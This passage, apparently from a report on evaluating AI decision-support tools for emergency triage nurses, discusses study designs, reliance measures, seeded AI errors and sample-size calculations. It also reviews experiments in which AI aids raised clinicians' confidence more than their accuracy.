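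Researchers have long known about this problem. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, an older mammography study with the same fixed order, plays it down, arguing that remembering an image doesn't mean reading it more accurately. That argument is reasonable for accuracy but less so for confidence, because familiarity alone can make people feel surer. The design is still common. About half of the 38 chest-imaging studies in the review *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance* let readers see and change their unaided answer.

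The size of a rise in confidence can depend heavily on what researchers compare it with. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, students' mean confidence went from 5.2 before they used a language model to 7.0 afterwards, a rise of 1.8 points. Students in the control group, who could search the web but had no language model, ended at 6.1. Measured against them, the language model was worth 0.9 points, half as much. (In this case the extra confidence was deserved. The correct diagnosis was among the top five suggestions for 91% of the students with the language model and 47% of those without.)

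### Separate groups, or the same nurses with different patients

One remedy is to randomly assign the nurses to a group with the tool or a group without it, and have each nurse triage each patient once. But some people are habitually more confident than others. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, confidence varied strongly from person to person while accuracy hardly varied. With only ten nurses per group, one group could easily have more of the confident ones.

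It is usually better to have every nurse work both with and without the tool, but on different patients. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, 107 radiologists each read 60 chest X-ray cases once, with AI assistance on a random 30. A triage study could do the same with past patients, as long as some nurses assess each patient with the tool and others assess the same patient without it, so that neither condition has easier patients.

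If there are too few cases for that, nurses can see each patient twice in a balanced order. The nine readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had AI for half of the brain scans in their first session and for the other half in their second, at least four weeks later. Any benefit from a second look then applies equally to both conditions. Researchers can also put the session with AI first, as in *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*. Anything the physicians remembered would then favour the later session without AI. The comparison would still be biased, but against the AI, so a benefit from the AI would be harder to dismiss.

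With real patients, a department can alternate periods with and without the tool, since it can't easily switch the tool on and off from one patient to the next. In *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025), four Swiss emergency departments did this with a program that suggests diagnoses. Two weeks after each visit, staff who didn't know whether the program had been in use looked for signs of a poor diagnosis, such as a changed diagnosis or an unplanned return. They found such signs in 18% of patients both with and without the program. The trial took a year and screened 15,845 patients to include 1,204.

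Alternating periods with and without the tool protects against the effects of seasons and staff changes, which can distort a simple before-and-after study, but not against the effects of learning. A nurse who has seen the tool flag the same combination of symptoms for a month may keep noticing it after the tool is turned off, and the two conditions will then look more alike than they should.

### Whether the nurse answers first

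When nurses use the tool, researchers have to decide whether each nurse enters her own triage level before she sees its suggestion. Without that first answer, researchers can't tell from the record whether she relied on the tool.

However, asking for an answer first also changes how people work with the advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and Chappidi, 2022) compared this approach with showing the advice immediately in radiology. Participants who had to make a provisional decision rated the AI's advice as less useful, although they took no extra time. A hospital whose tool shows a suggestion as soon as the nurse enters the vital signs should therefore be careful with results from nurses who decided first. It could ask nurses for a provisional triage level for a random half of the patients and check whether that alone changes their confidence.

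With a first answer on record, researchers can calculate two reliance rates. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the definitions, which come from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

relative AI reliance = (first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right) ÷ (first answer wrong, advice right)

relative self-reliance = (first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right) ÷ (first answer right, advice wrong)

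The first rate measures how often people switch to correct advice when they were wrong, and the second measures how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong. Raees and Papangelis call failing to switch under-reliance and failing to keep the correct answer over-reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses both rates, which leave out cases where the person and the tool agreed from the start. With five ESI levels, neither rate covers cases where the nurse and the tool disagree and are both wrong, such as when the nurse assigns 4, the tool assigns 2, and the patient belongs in 3.

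Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured both rates in 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider running from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", and could revise each rating after seeing an AI's verdict. The researchers made the AI wrong about 5 of the 24 lesions and told participants it was 80% accurate. Like triage, the task required quick judgements on limited information, but the dermatologists were specialists working on familiar material without a queue.

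| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Share right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 | 10.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 | 85.6% |
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 | 99.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 | 0.5% |

When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer 10.0% of the time (relative AI reliance). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85.6% of the time (relative self-reliance). The 85.6% is weak evidence of good judgement because they seldom changed any answer, and they were more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice (14.4%) than a wrong answer for right advice. Overall, 142 answers improved and 88 got worse, so accuracy rose by one percentage point, to about 65%. Someone who followed the AI every time would have scored 79%.

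The rates depend partly on how Küper and colleagues scored the slider. They counted any position from 41 to 60 as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 65 to 58 on a malignant lesion was therefore scored as switching to a wrong answer, while one who moved from 20 to 55 was scored as not switching. When they instead measured how far people moved towards the advice, the dermatologists moved slightly further for correct than for incorrect advice. A triage study has less of this problem, because nurses choose a level rather than a point on a slider.

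Dermatologists who said they trusted the system more were more willing to follow it, whether it was right or wrong.

### How many seeded errors to include

Each of Küper and colleagues' dermatologists saw five seeded errors, and on average had initially been right about only two or three of those lesions. That is enough to estimate a rate across the 223 participants but far too few to estimate one for an individual. More accurate tools leave even fewer such cases. If a triage tool is wrong about 10% of patients and nurses would have got 65% of those right on their own, only 6.5% of decisions count towards relative self-reliance. A study with 400 decisions would have 26 of them, and a rate of 85% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

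Adding errors solves that problem but makes the tool less realistic. The radiologists in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* saw 12 wrong results among 90 chest X-rays, or 13%. By contrast, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported on a mammography study in which the AI was wrong about 28 of 60 cases, and half of the six cases in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) came with poor advice. People who see an error in every second case may notice and start ignoring the tool, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would treat one that is usually right. An error rate of 15% to 25% is probably a sensible compromise for most triage studies.

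Researchers should report results for right and wrong advice separately, whatever share of the advice is wrong in the experiment. Suppose nurses are correct for 75% of patients when the advice is right and 45% when it is wrong. They would score 60% in an experiment where half the advice is deliberately wrong, but 72% with a real tool that errs 10% of the time. Nurses' confidence ratings should be adjusted to the real tool's error rate in the same way.

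The kind of error matters as well. Küper and colleagues seeded errors on randomly chosen lesions, regardless of difficulty. Real tools probably make more of their mistakes on unclear cases, where nurses are also unsure and a mistake is much harder to spot than an error on an obvious one. A hospital that has already tested its tool on past patients could reuse the tool's own mistakes in the comparison, including a good number of undertriages.

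What people hear about the tool beforehand can also affect their confidence. In the aneurysm study, researchers first showed readers five cases in which the AI was right, to build trust. A hospital that wants to know how its nurses will behave should give them the introduction they would get on the ward. Researchers should seed errors only in studies that use past or invented patients.

### How many decisions the comparison needs

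Accuracy takes far more decisions to measure than confidence does. Suppose a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. For a rise in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ with separate groups, the standard formula is:

decisions per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Detecting a rise from 65% to 70% takes 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.21) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,370 independent decisions per group.

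For a rise in mean confidence, the formula uses the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual ratings spread around their average:

ratings per group = 7.84 × 2 × (standard deviation ÷ rise)²

If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the tool raises them by 10 points, each group needs about 63 ratings (7.84 × 2 × (20 ÷ 10)²).

If a tool raises accuracy by 5 points and confidence by 10, a study with 63 decisions per group has an 80% chance of detecting the rise in confidence but only about a 9% chance of detecting the rise in accuracy. Roughly seven in ten such studies would find a significant rise in confidence but not in accuracy, and readers would conclude that the tool makes nurses overconfident. That could be true, since confidence rose by more than accuracy, but accuracy also improved and the studies were too small to detect it.

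Evaluators can avoid this by looking at the range of effects that fit the data. With 63 decisions per group, an observed rise of 5 points in accuracy is compatible with anything from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 21. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, for example, tested whether physicians would diagnose more accurately if they also judged whether to trust an AI's suggestions. Each physician diagnosed 20 cases. The ten who made this judgment got 41.5% right, and the ten who didn't got 46%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the results fit anything from a benefit of about 4 points to a harm of about 13.

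Having the same person answer before and after the advice introduces the second-look problem, but it requires fewer decisions because only the changed answers matter. If the tool turns 10% of decisions from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, about 470 decisions made twice are enough to detect the same 5-point gain. Küper and colleagues used this design, which is how they could detect a one-point gain.

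### Repeated decisions by the same nurse

The formulas assume that decisions are independent, and 20 ratings from one nurse aren't. If she is a confident person, most of the 20 will be high. The usual correction is to multiply the required number of decisions by:

1 + (decisions per nurse − 1) × ICC

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of total variation that comes from differences between nurses. It can be large for confidence. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, participants' average ratings had a standard deviation of a little over 10 points. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 20, the ICC is about (10 ÷ 20)², or 0.25. The ICC is likely to be much smaller for accuracy, since Yang and colleagues' participants were about equally accurate. Hautz and colleagues allowed for an ICC of 0.01 to 0.05 when they planned their trial, although their groups were whole departments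 rather than individual nurses.

| Change to detect | Independent decisions per group | ICC | Multiplier at 20 decisions per nurse | Nurses per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from 65% to 70% | 1,370 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 134 |
| Confidence up by 10 points | 63 | 0.25 | 5.75 | 19 |

The correction affects confidence more, but accuracy still needs seven times as many nurses. Asking each nurse for more ratings helps only up to a point, because the equivalent number of independent ratings can't exceed the number of nurses divided by the ICC. With five nurses and an ICC of 0.25, the limit is 20 independent ratings, even if each nurse triages a thousand patients.

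Ignoring this can produce false findings. When Cîrlig and colleagues' residents changed a classification, they raised it 125 times out of 216, or 58%. If the 216 changes were independent, the true share would probably lie between 51% and 64%, which would suggest that residents with AI lean towards greater suspicion. But the changes came from ten residents reading the same images. After Cîrlig and colleagues allowed for that, the range was 40% to 74%, which includes 50% and so is no evidence of a lean in either direction. The rise in confidence remained after the same correction.

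If each nurse works both with and without the tool, her habitual confidence affects both conditions equally and cancels out. For example, 40 nurses could each triage 60 past patients, 30 with the tool and 30 without, with no nurse seeing the same patient twice. That gives 1,200 decisions per condition, enough to detect a rise in accuracy of 5 to 6 percentage points if the tool affects the nurses in similar ways. If the tool's recommendations were deliberately made wrong for 6 of the 30 patients each nurse triages with it, there would be 240 wrong recommendations in total. The nurses in Jordi and colleagues' study had an hour for 30 written cases, so 60 would take each nurse about two hours.

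## When confidence or clarity rises and accuracy does not

In several experiments, an aid made people more confident in their decisions, or made the decisions seem clearer, with no measured gain in accuracy. None of these experiments took place at a triage desk. Most were also so small that they could detect a rise in confidence but miss a real rise in accuracy, so the evidence that accuracy didn't improve is often weaker than the evidence that confidence or clarity did.

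### A display that organised the facts

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to triage, in which 34 doctors and one nurse practitioner from six American hospital systems made decisions about badly injured children. Each heard 12 simulated cases based on past patients, in recordings of about 90 seconds that imitated the spoken reports of an ambulance crew and an examining clinician. They had until 30 seconds after each recording ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. As in triage, participants had little time and incomplete information, but they were choosing treatments for one patient at a time, not ranking a queue.

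In three cases, participants had no aid. In three others, a screen collected facts from the recording as they came up, highlighted abnormal ones and used colour to show whether vital signs were changing. In the other six, the same screen also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment once the recording ended. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong. One participant had technical trouble, so the analysis covers 34 people and 816 decisions.

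Participants ranked the screen that only organised facts as more effective than no support, but their accuracy hardly differed. The odds of a correct decision (the number right divided by the number wrong) were 1.26 times as high with the screen as without it. The 95% interval, 0.79 to 1.98, includes 1, which would mean no difference. With recommendations added, the ratio was 1.80 (95% interval 1.21 to 2.70).

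When Mastrianni and colleagues directly compared organised facts alone with facts plus recommendations, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (ratio 1.44, interval 0.96 to 2.14). The comparison therefore doesn't establish that recommendations help while organised facts only feel helpful. In about a third of the decisions with recommendations, participants had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared, and until then the two displays worked in the same way. Yet answers that participants settled on during the recording were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with facts alone. Part of that difference arises because people who later corrected a wrong answer no longer count among the early deciders, but the recommendations can't explain the rest.

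Participants also ranked the three kinds of support only once, at the end, and never rated how sure they were about a particular child. The experiment therefore shows that the display seemed more useful to them than the accuracy results could confirm, but it can't show whether anyone became overconfident.

### Sixteen clinicians, eight accuracy scores

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* did collect confidence for each case. It tested AICare, a system that charts a patient's estimated risk over time, lists the factors behind the estimate and adds a summary written by a language model. The participants were 16 clinicians in three Chinese hospital departments, including two nurses and two medical students. Most estimated whether patients with kidney failure would die within a year, and three estimated the risk of premature birth. Each judged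 five cases with AICare and five from a plain record, and about half used AICare first. These tasks were further from triage than the trauma cases, because the clinicians had long medical histories to study and no patients were waiting.

Mean confidence showed a statistically significant increase, from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale (p = 0.018). Accuracy also rose, from 62.5% to 72.5%, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.619).

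The accuracy figures cover only eight of the 16 clinicians, all from one hospital. Eight people judging five cases each make 40 decisions per condition, so the apparent rise in accuracy is from 25 correct decisions to 29. If the decisions were independent, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 30. They weren't independent, so the real range is probably wider. Mean confidence among the same eight clinicians rose from 3.63 to 3.90, which was not statistically significant either, though only narrowly (p = 0.052).

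The scoring was also coarse. Clinicians placed each patient in one of four risk bands, but the analysis counted only whether the band was in the upper or lower half of the scale. If a doctor moved a patient from the 25–50% band to the 0–25% band and the patient survived, the better estimate did not improve the doctor's accuracy score.

The most worrying figures are for junior clinicians, whose confidence rose more than that of seniors (0.69 points against 0.22 across all 16 participants). Among the eight participants with accuracy scores, the three juniors' correct decisions fell from 11 to 9 out of 15, while the five seniors' rose from 14 to 20 out of 25. A tool that made inexperienced staff more confident but less accurate would be dangerous, though a drop of two correct decisions among three people can't establish that AICare did this.

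### After the explanation appeared

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students in scientific and technical subjects up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. For each puzzle, the students chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could revise both after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines of reasoning from a language model or a heat map of the parts of the picture that had most affected the AI's answer.

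| Stage | Share correct | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved the students' accuracy but did not make them more confident. The explanation raised their confidence by a small but statistically significant amount, with no improvement in accuracy.

Every third look at a puzzle came with an explanation, so the extra look itself could account for some of the rise in confidence, as it could for the radiology residents who read their mammograms twice. Students' confidence didn't rise on their second look, which is some evidence against this. But many of them had just learned that the AI disagreed with them, which could have offset any confidence they gained from looking again.

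*From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* (Ocker-Serger, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026), a review, describes an experiment that compared AI support with and without explanations. Explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic confidence by 12.3% and their trust in the system by 17.5%, but did not further improve accuracy. Of the 33 studies in the review, 28 reported outcomes such as confidence, workflow or acceptance, while only one observed a change in how doctors managed patients.

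The confidence that explanations produce can also be justified. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. Students who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right. Those who also read explanations from a language model got 72.5% right, better than the AI alone, and gave the help high ratings for clarity.

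Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers can easily compare a written explanation with a written argument but struggle to match words to shapes. The two experiments also used different AI models, so this is only one possible reason. If they are right, an explanation in a triage tool should help most when it refers to something the nurse can check in the notes, such as a blood pressure reading or a medicine. It would help less with things the nurse can see but the tool has no data on, such as how ill the patient looks.

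### Aids that made cases seem harder or left confidence alone

Searches of the medical and computing literature found no triage experiment that measured perceived ambiguity (how open a case seems to different interpretations) with and without a tool. Difficulty ratings are the nearest substitute, although a case can be difficult for reasons other than ambiguity.

In one experiment with such ratings, an AI made cases seem harder. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians to treat four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using records of real cases. They decided whether to change each patient's fluids and blood pressure drugs. They had no AI for the first patient and a one-line AI recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a chart of the measurements that had most influenced the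 AI, and for the fourth, a chart that ranked five possible treatments.

On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated cases 1.08 points harder with the ranked treatments than without AI (95% interval 0.46 to 1.71). Their confidence in their own treatment choices didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. One clinician said that working out where a surprising recommendation came from took "a little bit more mental energy".

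The design may have exaggerated the effect. The ranked treatments always came last, so tiredness could have contributed. Sivaraman and colleagues also picked moments when the AI recommended something different from what clinicians usually did. A triage tool that agrees with the nurse about most patients might make the cases where they agree seem easier. Since there was no agreed right answer for these patients, the experiment can't show whether the extra difficulty led to better decisions.

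The clinicians also rated how much the AI had affected their confidence. These ratings were 1.08 points higher when the AI showed the chart of measurements than when it gave only the recommendation. Like the physicians who used MedAssist, they said the AI had raised their confidence, but their direct ratings of confidence didn't clearly show an increase.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, found that accuracy can rise while confidence stays the same. They tested an AI that shows which cues it has detected, such as "time pressure" in an email. One version also lets people correct those cues and see whether the AI's verdict changes. The participants were members of the public, not clinicians, and each sorted ten items into two classes.

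| Task and participants | Accuracy with no AI | Accuracy with cues people could correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent or legitimate emails (363 people) | 76% | 83% | No significant difference |
| Two species of sparrow (342 people) | 73% | 83% | Median rose from 3 to 4 on a scale of 0 to 6 |

An employer who judged the email tool by its users' confidence would have missed a real improvement. With the sparrows, confidence and accuracy rose together.

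Explanations don't always raise confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's mean confidence in their decisions was between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, with or without explanations from the AI. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that users of a staff-planning tool looked at its explanations and liked them, but their confidence and the number of suggestions they accepted didn't change significantly. Scheduling staff isn't a clinical decision, but these results are a reason not to assume that adding explanations to a tool will make nurses more confident.

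### Why a decision might feel clearer

One possible reason confidence rises when accuracy does not is that people mistake an explanation that is easy to read for one with strong evidence behind it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give an AI's advice, without necessarily helping them judge whether the advice is correct. This could be because the explanations are easy to read, but it could also be because clinicians respond to their content.

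None of the experiments in this section presented the same facts and recommendation in both polished and clumsy wording, as a proper test would. There is also some evidence that clarity doesn't depend on good prose. In a further puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who saw the AI's probability for each answer rated their aid 4.42 out of 5 for clarity, while students who read a written explanation rated theirs 3.50.

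A decision might also feel clearer because the person sees fewer alternatives. A nurse who sees only "Level 3" on the screen isn't reminded of the reasons to choose Level 2. This fits Sivaraman and colleagues' results, in which cases seemed hardest when the AI displayed five treatments.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, several of the same researchers later randomly assigned 228 American critical care physicians to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or a list of treatments to avoid. Some physicians disliked seeing several options, and one wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." The listed outcomes didn't include a confidence rating, so these comments are the main evidence about how clear the decisions felt.

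The single recommendation doesn't appear to have made decisions worse. Physicians who saw it chose the treatment experts rated best 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those who saw several options and 47.1% for decisions without AI, although neither difference was statistically significant. Always following the recommendation would have matched the experts' top choice only 31.8% of the time. When the advice was poor, physicians often chose a treatment close to the recommended one instead, which was frequently better. So a tool that hides alternatives might make a decision feel clearer without making it worse, at least when the users are specialists who will adjust the advice.

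The best-supported idea is that an aid makes people feel they have checked their reasoning. A chief physician described using AICare as "a process of verification and comparison", in which she tested whether her reasoning agreed with the data. A critical care trainee in Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment also used the display to check their logic. Alanazi and colleagues report that most of the intensive care nurses they interviewed valued AI tools partly for validating their assessments. These are people's own accounts of their thinking and may be incomplete.

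In the sparrow experiment, confidence was significantly higher than with no AI only in the group that could correct the AI's cues. The checking was useful for some of these people, since they were right 88% of the time when they changed a cue and 79% when they didn't. With the emails, where the cues were more a matter of opinion, the figures were 82% and 83%. However, people chose when to change a cue, so the sparrow figures may partly reflect which birds they examined more closely or which people bothered to make changes. About a third of the group never changed a cue.

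Checking an aid adds little when it only repeats what the person already knows. In the trauma experiment, participants gave about half of their first answers after hearing the vital signs but before hearing the main examination findings. If a doctor decides on a transfusion because of low blood pressure, and the screen then shows the same reading in a warning colour, she may feel that the screen confirms her decision. But she has no new evidence, and neither did the nurse whose tool repeated the heart rate of the man with abdominal pain.

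### From "no significant difference" to "no improvement"

A result of "no significant difference" can be consistent with a large effect. Converting the odds ratios into accuracy makes this easier to see. About 56% of unaided decisions in the trauma experiment were right, so the odds of a right decision were 56 ÷ 44, or 1.27. To find the range of accuracy with the aid that would fit the data, we multiply these odds by each end of the odds ratio's interval, then divide each product by itself plus one. These ranges are approximate because the researchers adjusted their ratios for differences between cases.

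| Comparison with no AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Unaided accuracy | Accuracy with the aid that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma, organised facts | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) | 56% | 50% to 72% |
| Trauma, facts and recommendations | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) | 56% | 61% to 77% |
| Sepsis, several options | 1.08 (0.72 to 1.63) | 47% | 39% to 59% |
| Sepsis, one recommendation | 1.69 (1.10 to 2.58) | 47% | 49% to 70% |

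The display that organised facts might have made the trauma decisions anywhere from 6 points less accurate to 16 points more accurate. A hospital would probably buy a tool that improved accuracy by 16 points, so this experiment doesn't show that the display is useless.

The p-values in the sepsis results can be misleading on their own. For physicians who saw several options, the p-value was 0.98, but this doesn't prove that the advice made no difference, because the data fit anything from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 12. For the single recommendation, the whole interval lies above 1, yet the paper reports the difference as non-significant, with a p-value of 0.077. This is probably because the researchers corrected the p-values for multiple comparisons but didn't widen the intervals to match.

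Evaluators who want to claim that a tool doesn't improve accuracy should first decide what size of improvement would matter. If they choose 5 percentage points, the whole confidence interval for the difference has to lie below 5 points. When accuracy is about 65%, an interval that extends 5 points either side of the observed difference requires about 700 independent decisions per condition. The trauma experiment had 204 decisions without an aid and 204 with the organised facts.

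The puzzle experiment is better evidence that confidence can rise without accuracy, because it detected a rise of almost 13 points after students saw the AI's answer. If the explanation had helped as much, the experiment would probably have shown it. It could still have missed a gain of 3 or 4 points, and Cohen and colleagues advise caution about null results from so small a group.

A rise in confidence isn't necessarily a bad sign, even if accuracy really did stay the same. Suppose nurses are right about 80% of their patients but say on average that they are 70% sure. A tool that raises their confidence to 80% has improved their calibration without changing any decisions. None of the experiments above could show this, because none asked people to estimate their chance of being right.

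### When clarity is a benefit in itself

If a study large enough to settle the question shows that a tool leaves accuracy roughly unchanged, a hospital might still want the tool because it makes the work easier. AICare seems to have done so, as clinicians' ratings of their mental workload fell from 47.5 to 41.6 out of 100, a statistically significant drop. But the 12 clinicians with usable screen recordings were no faster, averaging 118 seconds per case with AICare and 113 without it. Neither display in the trauma experiment had a detectable effect on how long people took to decide. Staff who say that a tool makes decisions easier may well be right, but a hospital that hopes to save time would need to measure how long those decisions take.

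Less doubt could also benefit patients directly. The triage nurses interviewed for *Assessments Under Pressure* said that uncertainty could lead to unnecessary tests. A nurse who feels surer might order fewer unnecessary blood tests, which would be an improvement even if the accuracy of her triage levels did not change.

Doubt makes a nurse take a second blood pressure reading or ask a colleague to look at a patient. A tool that saves her 30 seconds on each of 40 patients saves 20 minutes a shift. That leaves more time for nursing if she no longer has to search three screens for a list of medicines, but if she has stopped repeating abnormal vital signs, a patient may get worse in the waiting room. A confidence survey would look the same in both cases, so the hospital would have to count repeat readings and undertriaged patients to tell the difference.

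## Whether confidence falls when the tool is wrong

A nurse's doubt is most useful when the tool is wrong about her patient, because a second look could then catch the error. To find out whether nurses doubt the tool when it is wrong, researchers must identify the wrong recommendations and look at the confidence ratings that followed them.

Studies can compare a clinician's confidence after wrong advice with her confidence before she saw the advice, or with her confidence after correct advice. Suppose a nurse's confidence rises from 60% to 65% after wrong advice and from 60% to 80% after correct advice. Wrong advice has made her more confident, but her ratings are still lower when the tool is wrong than when it is right, so they could help a department find the tool's errors.

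### Fifty GPs and two wrong diagnoses

An early experiment shows how much the two comparisons can differ. In spring 2020, Micocci, Borsci and colleagues showed 50 general practitioners (GPs) pictures of ten skin lesions with short notes about each patient (*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 2021). The GPs gave a diagnosis, chose a plan and rated their confidence, then did all three again after seeing a fictitious AI's verdict. The plans included an urgent referral within two weeks, a routine referral and discharge with advice, so the task was partly triage. However, the GPs had no queue to manage and knew that the patients weren't real.

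The AI was right about eight lesions and wrong about two.

| Lesions | Correct diagnoses before AI | Correct diagnoses after AI | Confidence before AI | Confidence after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 everyday lesions, AI right | 73.6% | 86.8% | 66.8% | 79.5% |
| 3 uncertain lesions, AI right | 37.5% | 54.0% | 61.8% | 63.3% |
| 2 lesions, AI wrong | 46.0% | 22.0% | 60.0% | 65.7% |

Wrong advice cut correct diagnoses by 24 points, while mean confidence rose by 5.7 points. Micocci and colleagues describe confidence as unaffected, so the rise was presumably not statistically significant, and a second look at the pictures could account for some of it. But confidence showed no sign of falling, as it would have to do to be a useful warning that the tool was wrong.

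Final confidence averaged 73.4% across the eight lesions with right advice, 7.7 points higher than after wrong advice. But the difference was already 4.9 points before the GPs saw any advice. Most of it therefore arose because the GPs found the lesions with wrong advice harder to judge, not because they noticed anything about the AI's verdict.

A clinic that first rechecked the lesions its GPs were least sure about would have started with the three uncertain ones, where 46% of the final diagnoses were wrong. It would have reached the two lesions with wrong advice later, even though 78% of those diagnoses were wrong.

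One of the two lesions was a cancer that the AI called benign, the equivalent of undertriage. The share of the 50 GPs who chose the right plan for it fell from 76% to 46%, while the GPs' mean confidence went from 62.5% to 64%. With only two lesions, a peculiarity of either picture could have greatly affected these results.

### What the 2026 review counted

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen of the studies separated right advice from wrong. Wrong advice usually made clinicians' decisions worse but, more reassuringly, it also lowered their confidence in those decisions, with one exception, according to the review.

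The statement about confidence rests on just three experiments. Confidence fell in the experiments on chest X-rays and heart tracings, but not in the one on choosing antidepressants. The GP experiment is among the 45 studies, but Jackson and colleagues don't count its confidence result. If they had, the total would be two falls in four experiments.

The review also doesn't give the size of the falls, which matters in practice. Suppose nurses' ratings average 80% after right advice and 75% after wrong advice, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A large study would find this difference statistically significant. But if the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating after wrong advice would be lower than a random one after right advice only 57% of the time. A charge nurse who used low ratings to find the tool's errors would do little better than chance.

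Only three of the 45 studies were about triage or risk assessment, and only three recruited nurses.

### Written explanations for the public and for physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether explanations make wrong AI advice more convincing. They asked 623 members of the public to judge whether each of 12 pictures showed a harmless mole or a melanoma. The AI classified ten pictures correctly and two incorrectly. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map, similar pictures, or a short explanation written by a language model.

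With the written explanations, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With the prediction alone, it rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. The explanations still raised accuracy by 7.7 points overall because the AI was right five times out of six.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News article about the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports that people were more confident in their wrong answers when a language model helped them. The 2025 version supports this less directly. It reports that the written explanations weakened the correlation between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong. That would happen if people who followed the AI became more confident, but also if people who rightly rejected it became less confident.

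The second group, 153 primary care physicians, had the harder task of naming the skin disease from a picture without a list of options. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is somewhat better evidence that experience protects people. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they gave right answers only when the AI was right. But someone who ignored the AI's wrong prediction and made a different mistake would also fit that definition. The students may have both deferred more and known less about skin disease.

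The physicians' resistance also seemed to depend on when they saw the advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study by Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, stresses that even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

The physicians' confidence ratings are among the more encouraging results for confidence as a signal. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with the written explanations. When the AI was wrong, the match between confidence and accuracy held up better with these explanations than with the other displays. Part of the improvement may have arisen because when physicians are almost always wrong, their accuracy varies too little to correlate strongly with confidence. Each physician also saw only two or three wrong predictions, too few to show whether any individual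 physician could tell when to doubt the AI.

### Surer after changing to the wrong answer

The GP and dermatology experiments report average confidence after wrong advice. That average combines people who followed the advice with people who rejected it and had good reason to feel sure. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, looked separately at people who changed their minds.

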